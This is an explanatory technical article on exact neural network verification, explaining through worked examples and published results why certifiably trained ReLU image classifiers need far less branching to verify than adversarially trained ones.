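# Why certifiably trained networks are easier to verify exactly than ordinary ones

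## Exact verification and three ways to train a network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than tests on individual inputs, to establish how a trained network behaves. A verifier takes a region of inputs, usually an infinite set, and a property that the network's output should have, and tries to determine whether any input in the region violates the property. Given enough time, an exact verifier (also called "complete") always either proves the property or returns an input that violates it.

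The time an exact verifier needs varies enormously, and the size of the network explains less of this variation than one might expect. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran one exact verifier on two image classifiers with identical layers, and it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for one and 136 seconds for the other. The two networks differed in how they had been trained. The verifier receives only the finished weights, so training can affect verification time only through those weights. The explanation depends on what an exact verifier spends its time on and what each kind of training minimises.

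### The robustness query

Most verification research concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. A standard test case is MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. A classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits and predicts the digit with the highest score.

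If a network correctly classifies an image c as a 7, the region to check for a perturbation radius ε contains every image x′ whose brightness values are within the valid range and satisfy |x′ᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i. The query is whether 7 keeps the highest score throughout this region. At ε = 0.1, each pixel can independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. For colour images, researchers usually give the radius in units of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

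The query amounts to minimising margins. The margin against a rival digit is the correct digit's score minus the rival's. If the smallest margin over the region is positive for every rival, the network is robust at that image. Any point in the region with a negative margin is a counterexample, usually called an adversarial example.

In practice there is a third outcome, a timeout, because verifiers run under a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification instance as a property, a network and a timeout. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A timeout leaves open whether the property holds, since the search did not finish.

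An incomplete verifier computes with an outer approximation of the network's possible outputs, so it can prove some true properties but must leave others undecided. Tjeng and colleagues point out that an exact verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries undecided. Extra time helps the exact verifier but not the incomplete one, which is limited by its approximation.

Exact verification can be slightly inexact in practice, because the algorithms mostly reason about real numbers, while computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues re-run every submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. They concede that points extremely close to a boundary can still change sides depending on the numerical details.

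### Stable and unstable neurons

The networks alternate linear layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a number z, called the pre-activation, and outputs y = max(z, 0), so it leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) note in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that if a network had no ReLUs, a single linear program (a minimisation with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly) would answer the query. ReLUs make verification harder because each one follows one of two linear rules, depending on the sign of z, and the verifier may have to consider both.

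Often it does not have to. Before the main search, the verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation, valid for every input in the region. Three cases follow:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and y = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and y = z.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the bounds leave both rules possible.

A toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows the difference. Each input is centred at 0.5 with radius 0.1, so it ranges over [0.4, 0.6]. One neuron has pre-activation 10·x₁ − 10·x₂ + 0.5, which ranges from 4 − 6 + 0.5 = −1.5 to 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the neuron is unstable. Another has pre-activation x₁ + 0.5, which ranges over [0.9, 1.1], so the neuron is always active and behaves as a linear function.

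The first neuron has such a wide range because its weights are large. The range also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same neuron ranges over [0.1, 0.9] and is stable. The number of unstable neurons in a network therefore depends on the image and the radius.

Xiao and colleagues define stability by the values a neuron actually takes over the region, but note that this is hard to compute directly and that verifiers use computed bounds instead. Loose bounds can straddle zero even when the true values never change sign, and the verifier then has to treat a stable neuron as unstable. In this report, "unstable" refers to the computed bounds, since those determine how much work the verifier has to do.

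### The mixed-integer encoding

To hand an unstable neuron to a solver without losing precision, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable a, equal to 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Four linear inequalities then replace the ReLU:

- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0 and the second requires y ≥ 0, so y = 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is never below l. When a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z and the first requires y ≥ z, so y = z, and the third excludes nothing. The inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. For the unstable neuron above, the upper limits are y ≤ 2.5·a and y ≤ z + 1.5·(1 − a), and the two lower limits are unchanged.

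A stable neuron needs none of this, because its rule is already linear (y = 0 or y = z). The number of binary variables for the ReLUs therefore equals the number of unstable neurons, not the total number of neurons. Xiao and colleagues say that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 require branching, will probably be much easier to verify than a network with 200 ReLUs that all require branching. In the worst case the solver must check every combination of phases, which is 2¹⁰⁰ in the first network and 2²⁰⁰ in the second. Nobody expects any method to avoid exponential growth on all networks, because the problem is NP-complete. In practice, solvers check only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and the size of that fraction depends on the quality of their relaxations.

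### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The problem loses its binary variables and becomes a linear program, at the price of admitting outputs that the network cannot produce. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities leaves

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The base has length −l and the height is u, so the area is −l·u/2. The true ReLU runs along two sides of the triangle, and everything else inside is error.

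In the toy network, the triangle's area is 1.5 × 2.5/2 = 1.875. The error is largest at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 and the triangle allows any value up to 0.9375. For a stable neuron, the triangle becomes a line and the error is zero, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) describe in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*.

This triangle is the smallest convex region around a single ReLU. But treating each neuron separately limits how tight the final bounds can be, even if the solver handles the relaxed problem perfectly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes its title from this limit. Many fast verifiers use a looser region. They replace the triangle's two lower sides with one line through the origin and tune its slope between 0 and 1, as described in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis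 in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). With a single line, passing bounds through many layers takes little computation.

### Branch and bound

Exact verifiers reduce relaxation error by splitting the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several seemingly different earlier exact methods are all forms of one procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron inactive and one with it active. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation, and the bound usually improves. The verifier discards every subproblem whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the others.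 Meanwhile it tries concrete inputs, and if one gives a negative margin, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. In the worst case it fixes every unstable neuron as active or inactive, and each remaining subproblem is then a linear program.

The toy network is small enough to follow the whole search by hand. Let y₁ be the output of the unstable neuron and y₂ the output of the stable one, and let the margin be 10·y₂ − y₁ − 8. The crudest bound takes the worst value of each neuron separately: 10 × 0.9 − 2.5 − 8 = −1.5. The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound of −0.25, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where it allows y₁ = 1.25 although the real neuron outputs 0.5. Both bounds are negative, so neither verifies the network, although no counterexample exists.

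The verifier now splits the problem into two cases. If the neuron is inactive, y₁ = 0 and the margin is 10·x₁ − 3, which is at least 1. If it is active, y₁ = 10·x₁ − 10·x₂ + 0.5, the x₁ terms cancel, and the margin is 10·x₂ − 3.5, which is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds. The verifier had to branch only because its first bound was too loose to show this.

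The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, still uses this design. It combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound, and adds a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

### What each kind of training minimises

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction is for a given input and its correct label. Natural training, also called standard or nominal training, minimises the average loss on the unperturbed data points, so the objective doesn't measure how the network behaves in the region around each image. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, remarks that the resulting networks are generally not very robust.

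The obvious remedy is to minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss within radius ε of each training image. Computing this loss exactly is as hard as verification, and training would require it for every image on every pass through the data. Practical methods therefore use a substitute, and they differ in whether it underestimates or overestimates the worst-case loss.

In adversarial training, an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the region, repeatedly moves it in directions that raise the loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. Training then minimises the loss at the final point. This loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss because the attack may miss the worst point.

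Certified training errs high. It runs a relaxation over the region, obtains a guaranteed lower bound on every margin, and computes the loss as though the network really attained all those bounds at once. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the relation as a chain of inequalities, which in words is

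loss at the attacked point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the relaxation.

The relaxation that needs the least compute for the right-hand side is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer. Many recent methods minimise a mixture of the two ends of the chain. They count as certified training here because part of their objective is a computed upper bound.

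The two substitutes affect the weights differently. An attack only runs the network at particular points, so adversarial training does not directly reward a tight relaxation. In certified training, the looseness of the relaxation is part of the loss. The optimiser can lower that loss by making the network more robust or by making the relaxation more accurate, and it generally does some of both. In the pair of networks at the start of this section, the one that was fast to verify came from certified training and the slow one from adversarial training.

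### Robust and provably robust

A network is robust at an image if no perturbation within the radius changes its answer. It is provably robust there if a given verifier can prove this within a given time. Robustness is a property of the function the network computes, while provable robustness also depends on the weights that implement that function, the verifier and the time limit.

Xiao and colleagues define two accuracies. True adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Provable adversarial accuracy, which most later papers call certified accuracy, is the share for which the verifier completes a proof before the timeout. Provable accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss perturbations that fool the network. On one certifiably trained MNIST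 network at the large radius of 0.4, the error under PGD attack was 39.22%, but the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues resolved every test image and found that the true error was 48.98%.

The gap between the outer two numbers can be very large. De Palma compares two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, at a radius of 2/255. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image, and the certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

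| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The two networks have nearly the same accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained network's result in the last column does not show that it is hopelessly fragile, because for roughly seven images in ten, the attack found no counterexample and the verifier found no proof. Some of those images may have counterexamples that the attack missed, but the table doesn't show how many. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is sometimes smaller. On TinyImageNet, a harder image collection, at the smaller radius of 1/255, the adversarially trained network reached 17.4% certified accuracy and 34.17% accuracy under attack.

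Conversely, a model can be certifiable without being robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be easy to certify, describes models for which a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. The formula makes proof trivial, but the model is not robust if those distances are tiny.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to verify. Albarghouthi observes that one can always rewrite a network so that a verifier based on approximation loses precision. For example, one can add two identical copies of the unstable toy neuron to a network and connect them to the margin with weights +100 and −100. Their contributions cancel for every input, so predictions don't change and attacks work exactly as well as before. But the triangle relaxation treats the copies as separate neurons, each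 of which can take any value in its own triangle, so at z = 0 their outputs can differ by 0.9375. The lower bound on the margin can therefore drop by as much as 93.75, and the verifier has to branch to tighten it again.

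## The 2019 mixed-integer study of identical architectures

The two networks with 3.5-second and 136-second queries come from a study by Tjeng and colleagues, published in its final version in 2019. Their main aim was to build a faster exact verifier, which they tested on MNIST classifiers that various groups had trained for robustness by different methods.

The verifier ran on a machine with eight processors and 8 GB of memory, and used the commercial solver Gurobi for its mixed-integer problems. It had up to 1,200 seconds for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images to determine whether any perturbation within radius 0.1 changes the network's answer.

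The fast and slow networks both have two convolutional layers, which apply small sets of weights called filters at many positions in the image, followed by an ordinary layer of 100 units. The first layer produces 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 values and the second 32 × 7 × 7 = 1,568. With the 100 units, each network has 4,804 ReLUs. The largest MNIST classifier in the earlier exact-verification papers that Tjeng and colleagues cite had 200 units.

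One copy was trained with a certified training method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. Their method bounds the answer to the triangle relaxation's linear program by using the program's dual, a companion problem for which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. The other was trained adversarially, with eight PGD steps per image at radius 0.1.

### Shrinking the query before the search

The verifier needs bounds on every pre-activation before it can set up the mixed-integer problem, and it can compute them in two ways. Interval arithmetic, the calculation behind interval bound propagation, is fast and treats the previous layer's outputs as independent. It gives the best possible bounds in the first layer, because the pixels do vary independently, but its bounds can become very loose in deeper layers. Alternatively, the verifier can minimise and maximise each pre-activation with a linear program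 covering all the earlier layers, which gives tighter bounds but takes much longer.

Tjeng and colleagues use a method they call progressive bounds tightening, in which the verifier starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only where a tighter bound could simplify the problem. If interval arithmetic places a pre-activation in [0.3, 5], the neuron is always active, and raising the lower limit to 0.8 would change nothing. If the interval is [−0.2, 5], a linear program is worth the time because it may show that the true minimum is above zero. When the researchers used linear programs throughout, the mean time to compute bounds on the certifiably trained network rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds per image, while the search itself took about as long as before.

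The verifier also simplifies the last step of the query, which checks whether the highest rival score can exceed the correct digit's score. Suppose the computed bounds put the score for the correct digit, 7, in [4, 9], the score for 1 in [−3, 2] and the score for 9 in [1, 6]. The verifier drops the 1 because its score is always below the 7's, but keeps the 9 because its score could be higher. It can also drop a rival that always scores below another rival. Each remaining label needs its own binary variable in the encoding of the maximum, so eliminating labels makes the problem smaller. If the correct digit's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all nine rivals, the image is already proved robust.

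Both steps depend on the computed bounds, so when a network's bounds are tight, more of its neurons are provably stable and more labels can be ruled out.

### The measured gap

Besides the two convolutional networks, the study included two smaller networks without convolutions. All figures are for radius 0.1 and are averages over the whole test set. Adversarial error is 100% minus the true adversarial accuracy.

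| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Mean time | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Linear-program bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s | 4.38% |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s | 9.68% |
| One hidden layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 s | 14.36% to 30.81% |

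Tjeng and colleagues describe the gap in verification time between the convolutional networks as two orders of magnitude, but their measured times differ by a factor of about 39. Verifying the full test set takes about ten hours for the certifiably trained network and nearly 16 days for the adversarially trained one.

The verifier resolved every image for the certifiably trained network, so 4.38% is its exact adversarial error. According to Tjeng and colleagues, this was the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at this radius. For the adversarially trained network, the verifier timed out on 300 images (3%), so the true error could be anywhere between 4.21% and 7.21%. The study therefore does not show which network is more robust. The adversarially trained network had the lower error on unperturbed images, 0.96% against 1.89%.

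The adversarially trained network was slow to verify in general, not only on the images that timed out. The images that the verifier resolved took about 100 seconds each on average, while the 300 timeouts, at 1,200 seconds each, added only 36 seconds to the average over all 10,000 images. The 39-fold ratio is too low by an unknown amount, because the verifier stopped those 300 searches before they finished.

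The networks also differ in how many of their stable neurons are always inactive rather than always active. The certifiably trained network had an average of 3,130 always-inactive neurons and 1,553 always-active ones, compared with 875 and 3,383 in the adversarially trained network. An always-inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so it passes no uncertainty to the next layer, while an always-active neuron passes on the whole range of its input. Having more always-inactive neurons probably helps keep the bounds tight in the certifiably trained network's later layers, although Tjeng and colleagues did not test this separately.

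The study compares only two networks, and their training recipes differed in more than the loss. The adversarial recipe included an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. Sparse weights generally make verification easier, so the penalty probably narrowed the gap. The study ran each recipe only once, so 39 may not be a typical ratio.

### Queries that end without branching

On the certifiably trained network, verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, with 3.44 seconds spent computing bounds and only 0.08 solving the resulting mixed-integer problem. The median number of search nodes was zero, and more than 95% of the queries needed no branching, so the exact verifier behaved like an incomplete one on most queries.

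This follows from how the network was trained. Kolter and Wong's training bound comes from the same linear program that a mixed-integer solver gets when it first relaxes the binary variables. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, their verifier quickly proves robustness wherever solving this linear program can. The best earlier guarantee already covered 94.18% of the test images. The network misclassified another 4.38%, either as given or after a perturbation. The exact verifier was the first to prove the remaining 1.44%, or 144 images, robust.

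The 39-fold ratio compares total times, and on the faster network nearly all of that time was spent computing bounds. The ratio for the search alone would probably be far larger.

Two further tests show that the certifiably trained network was easy to verify only when the verifier could prove most of the neurons stable. Tjeng and colleagues kept the network's weights and made the verifier's bounds looser. In the first test, the verifier computed bounds as though each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, and applied the radius only afterwards. The mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, a factor of about 700, and 0.47% of the images timed out. In the second test, the researchers replaced each pair of bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Every interval then straddles zero, so all 4,804 neurons need a binary variable. The mean solve time on the first 100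 images was 133 seconds, about 1,700 times the original, and three of those images timed out.

### A fast network without a certificate and a slow one with one

The two smaller networks break the pattern in opposite directions. The adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs took 3.69 seconds per image, and the verifier resolved all 10,000 images. Its share of unstable neurons, 14%, was higher than the 11% of the adversarially trained convolutional network, but amounted to only 55 neurons. Its training also made verification easier, because the PGD attack used radius 0.15, 1.5 times the radius used for verification, and the loss included a small L1 penalty on the first layer. Adversarial training can evidently produce a network that is quick to verify exactly, at least when the network is small.

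The network with 500 ReLUs was certifiably trained, but it was the slowest of the four to verify. On average 298 of its neurons were unstable, and the verifier could not eliminate any labels. The verifier timed out on 16.45% of the images, so certified training alone does not guarantee fast exact verification.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't rank the four networks correctly either. The network with 298 unstable neurons took more than twice as long as the one with 546. In the worst case each unstable neuron doubles the work, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also notes, so the 425 extra ones in the adversarially trained convolutional network could have multiplied it by 2⁴²⁵, but the measured factor was 39. The number of eliminated labels ranks all four correctly, from 6.57 for the fastest to none for the slowest. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but this ordering makes sense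 because a label is eliminated only if the bounds on the final scores are tight, and those bounds reflect the relaxation error from the whole network. A count of unstable neurons ignores how large each neuron's error is and how much it affects the output.

The slow network has remained a difficult test case. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tuned Gurobi's settings automatically and ran several complementary configurations in parallel. On this network, this made the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues 4.7 times faster on average for images that at least one of the untuned methods could solve, but it reduced the number of timeouts by a factor of only 1.42. Poor default settings therefore explain part of the difficulty, but many images still timed out after tuning.

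### Certificates tied to one relaxation

The slow network came from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The paper's certificate bounds how fast the margin can change. If the absolute entries of the margin's gradient sum to at most G everywhere in the region, then changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε·G, so an image with a larger margin is provably robust.

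For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the margin is

v₁s₁W₁ + v₂s₂W₂ + … + vₘsₘWₘ,

where Wⱼ holds the weights into neuron j, vⱼ is the neuron's weight in the margin, and sⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Raghunathan and colleagues let every sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the image. They then bound the largest possible gradient with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. The result depends only on the weights, so one computation per pair of classes serves every image.

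This explains why training on the certificate leaves so many neurons unstable. The bound assumes that every neuron may switch, even one that is provably stable around a particular image, so making neurons stable does not tighten it. Training instead lowers G, which limits the effect of switching. Stable neurons do tighten Kolter and Wong's bound, because each neuron that becomes stable removes a triangle and its error.

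The difference is visible in the finished weights. In a follow-up paper, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, compared the slow network with one of the same size trained by Kolter and Wong's method. On a typical image, 75% of the hidden units in the slow network could switch between active and inactive, against 20% in the other. (Tjeng and colleagues found about 60% for the slow network, probably because they also required perturbed pixels to stay between 0 and 1, which shrinks the region.)

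Each certificate was almost useless on the network trained for the other. The follow-up paper tested both certificates, along with a new semidefinite relaxation that no network had been trained for, on 1,000 test images at radius 0.1. The last three rows give the share of images each method failed to certify.

| | Trained on gradient bound | Trained on linear-program bound | Adversarially trained |
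|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Linear-program bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| New semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The PGD attack succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the images, so the 97% and 93% mostly reflect the certificates, not fragile networks. The mixed-integer verifier starts from the linear-program relaxation, which proves almost no images robust on the network trained on the gradient bound, so the verifier has to find proofs there by branching. The gradient bound itself proved 372 images robust that the exact verifier timed out on. Adding those proofs would lower the upper limit on the network's adversarial error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

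Poor transfer is not inevitable, however, since the new relaxation did well on all three networks although none had been trained for it. It represents products of neuron values as well as the values themselves, so it can account for two neurons depending on the same pixels, whereas the triangle relaxation handles each neuron separately. On the slow network it left 20% of images uncertified, compared with about 31% for the exact verifier with its 20-minute limit. The new relaxation required a lot of computation, about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor. But its result suggests that the slow network is hard mainly for verifiers that rely on linear relaxations and stable neurons, and an exact verifier built around a semidefinite relaxation might rank the four networks differently.

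The linear-program bound failed on every image for the adversarially trained network in the last column, yet the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues resolved every image on its own small adversarially trained network in seconds. The networks are different, and the follow-up paper computed its intermediate bounds by interval arithmetic alone, but the contrast still suggests that a failed relaxation need not mean a long solve time. A short search can be enough when few neurons are unstable and the intermediate bounds are tighter.

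### What happens at other radii

A certifiably trained network is easy to verify at the radius it was trained for, but it can abruptly become harder to verify at a slightly larger one. Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius between 0.09 and 0.11 and counted the neurons that the verifier could prove stable. As expected, the number fell as the radius grew. In the convolutional network trained on the linear-program bound at radius 0.1, it dropped sharply once the radius passed 0.102.

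A plausible reason is that the training loss promotes neuron stability only up to radius 0.1. Many neurons could then have bounds that barely exclude zero. Widening the region by a few per cent would make some of these neurons unstable, and each one would loosen the bounds in the next layer, which could make more neurons unstable.

The other two networks, the small adversarially trained one and the one trained on the gradient bound, showed no such jump. The gradient-bound network's result fits the explanation, because its training never rewarded stability. The adversarially trained network provides little evidence either way, because every radius tested was well below its training radius of 0.15.

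Exact verification can stay fast at larger radii if the training radius grows with them. Tjeng and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture on the linear-program bound at radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and verified each network at its own radius. The mean times were 7.32, 5.13 and 5.07 seconds, and the verifier resolved every image. However, the error on unperturbed images rose from 1.89% at radius 0.1 to 4.23%, 11.40% and 26.13% at the three larger radii. For adversarially trained networks, by contrast, *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that verifiability declines as the radius increases. Some of that decline may reflect lost robustness, since no verifier can prove a false property.

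### The missing naturally trained network

All four networks in the main comparison were trained for robustness, so the 39-fold gap is between certified and adversarial training and does not directly measure how either compares with ordinary training.

Tjeng and colleagues say that the verifier could prove very few ReLUs stable in networks not trained to be robust, but they give no count. If this holds generally, adversarial training already removes much of the difficulty. In the slower of the two convolutional networks, the verifier could still prove 89% of the neurons stable.

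The only networks in the study with no robust training were two tiny ones with 20 units per hidden layer, which appeared in a different experiment. In that experiment, the verifier had no fixed radius or time limit and had to find the smallest perturbation that would turn an image into a chosen wrong digit. It succeeded on every image tested, two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier. When the size of a perturbation was its largest change to any pixel, the best distance that incomplete verifiers could guarantee was less than half the true one. A network robust up to radius 0.1 might therefore get a guarantee of less than 0.05. Relaxations were evidently loose even on these small networks, but the exact verifier had so few neurons to split that it could still finish. Later studies compared natural training with the other two kinds on larger networks.

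## Adding and removing unstable neurons on purpose

Networks trained with different methods differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes verification slow. A more direct test is to change the number of unstable neurons and measure the verification time again. Some researchers have changed the training so that more neurons became stable, and others have rewritten trained networks so that stable neurons became unstable.

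### Sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues wanted adversarially trained networks that an exact verifier could handle. They used the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and the same convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, on MNIST at radius 0.1. After adversarial training alone, the verifier could prove only 19 of the first 100 test images robust, even with an hour for each. They then added three simplifications, one at a time:

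- L1 regularisation adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss.
- Weight pruning sets every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to exactly zero.
- ReLU pruning replaces a ReLU with the constant zero if it is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it is inactive on fewer than 10%.

The last row of the table adds their stability loss, described below. Solve times exclude computing bounds and setting up the problem.

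| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s |

The drop from 2,970 to 22 seconds exaggerates the effect of L1 regularisation, because the verifier had 3,600 seconds per image in the first row and only 120 in the others. With the L1 penalty, about 14% of the images timed out, and they account for three quarters of the 22-second average. If each of them had used a full hour, the average would have been about 500 seconds. With a one-hour limit for both, the penalty would make verification between 6 and 135 times faster, assuming that the first 100 images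 are typical. The penalty clearly helps, since with it the verifier proved four times as large a share of images under a thirtieth of the time limit per image.

The L1 penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons, so its effect doesn't show that sparse weights matter more than stable neurons. If each pixel can move by ε in both directions, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron has a range of width 2ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The unstable toy neuron has weights 10 and −10, so at ε = 0.1 the width is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which matches its range of [−1.5, 2.5]. The L1 penalty reduces this sum, and a narrower range is less likely to include zero. Xiao and colleagues point out that adversarial training has a similar effect, at least in a purely linear network. There an attack can shift the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against attacks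 keeps that sum small.

The total solve time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time for each. Stable neurons reduce the number of subproblems, and zero weights make each linear program smaller. Weight pruning nearly isolates the effect of smaller programs, because it left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged. It roughly halved the mean solve time and cut the setup time from 79 to 19 seconds. L1 regularisation gave a much larger gain, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from each effect.

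The slower convolutional network in the mixed-integer study was also trained with an L1 penalty and had 546 unstable neurons, close to the 505 here. Without the penalty, it might have had around 1,500.

### The ReLU stability loss

To target instability directly, Xiao and colleagues needed a training term that falls when a neuron becomes stable. The obvious measure of stability is sign(u)·sign(l), which equals 1 when the neuron's bounds, u and l, have the same sign and −1 when the neuron is unstable. Gradient-based training cannot use this measure because a slight change to the weights almost never flips a sign, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

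The ReLU stability loss replaces the two signs with a smooth function. For each neuron it adds

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The minus sign is there because training minimises the loss. The unstable toy neuron has u·l = 2.5 × (−1.5) = −3.75, so it contributes −tanh(−2.75) ≈ 0.99, almost the maximum penalty. The stable one, with range [0.9, 1.1], has u·l = 0.99 and contributes about −0.96. The optimiser adds up these terms over all neurons, multiplies the sum by a chosen weight and adds it to the adversarial loss.

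The triangle relaxation of an unstable neuron has area −l·u/2, so a lower stability loss means a smaller triangle. This can reduce relaxation error even in neurons that stay unstable. Any speed-up from this loss may therefore come partly from tighter relaxations, not only from fewer neurons to split.

The loss affects some neurons more strongly than others. Its slope with respect to u·l is steepest at u·l = −1, and at the toy neuron's −3.75 it is less than 2% of that maximum. A small change in u·l therefore reduces the loss most for neurons whose bounds only slightly cross zero.

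Training needs bounds for every neuron on every image, so Xiao and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic. Where these bounds are loose, the loss needlessly penalises some stable neurons. A refined version tightens the bounds by cancelling terms that pass through always-active neurons. For example, let an input x range over [0, 1] and let two neurons compute x + 2 and −x + 2. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, but both neurons are always active, so the sum is exactly 4. Training with the refined bounds gave 101 unstable neurons and a mean solve time of 0.49 seconds, compared with 158 and 0.96 seconds with plain interval arithmetic.

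To measure the effect of the loss alone, Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without it, all of which had the three simplifications. On MNIST, the loss reduced the mean solve time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds at radius 0.1 (13 times faster), from 9.41 to 1.13 at 0.2 (8 times) and from 11.80 to 2.78 at 0.3 (4 times). Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in each case. At radius 0.1, accuracy under PGD attack was 95.12% without the loss and 95.13% with it, so greater robustness does not explain the faster verification. With a heavier weight on the loss, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons and verification was 65 times faster, while accuracy fell by one percentage point.

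The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, with speed-ups of 1.6 times at radius 2/255 and 3.7 times at 8/255. At the larger radius, the share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the loss affected more than how easy the networks were to verify.

As in the mixed-integer study, the number of unstable neurons predicted solve time poorly. That CIFAR-10 network had 54 on average and took 22 seconds per image, while the MNIST network with 101 took half a second. Xiao and colleagues report that some queries took a long time despite having few binary variables, and they leave open which other properties of a network make it hard to verify.

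### Training for consistent neuron behaviour

The stability loss depends on bounds for one chosen radius. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* introduces a method that needs no bounds. It trains the network so that neurons tend to stay in the same phase, active or inactive, when the input changes slightly.

For each training image, the method searches for a nearby image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, using repeated gradient steps as in a PGD attack. In each layer, it compares the two images by the cosine similarity between their pre-activation vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It uses this measure because comparing signs neuron by neuron would again give no useful gradient. Layers with fewer neurons get more weight. Another term keeps the network's outputs for the two images close together.

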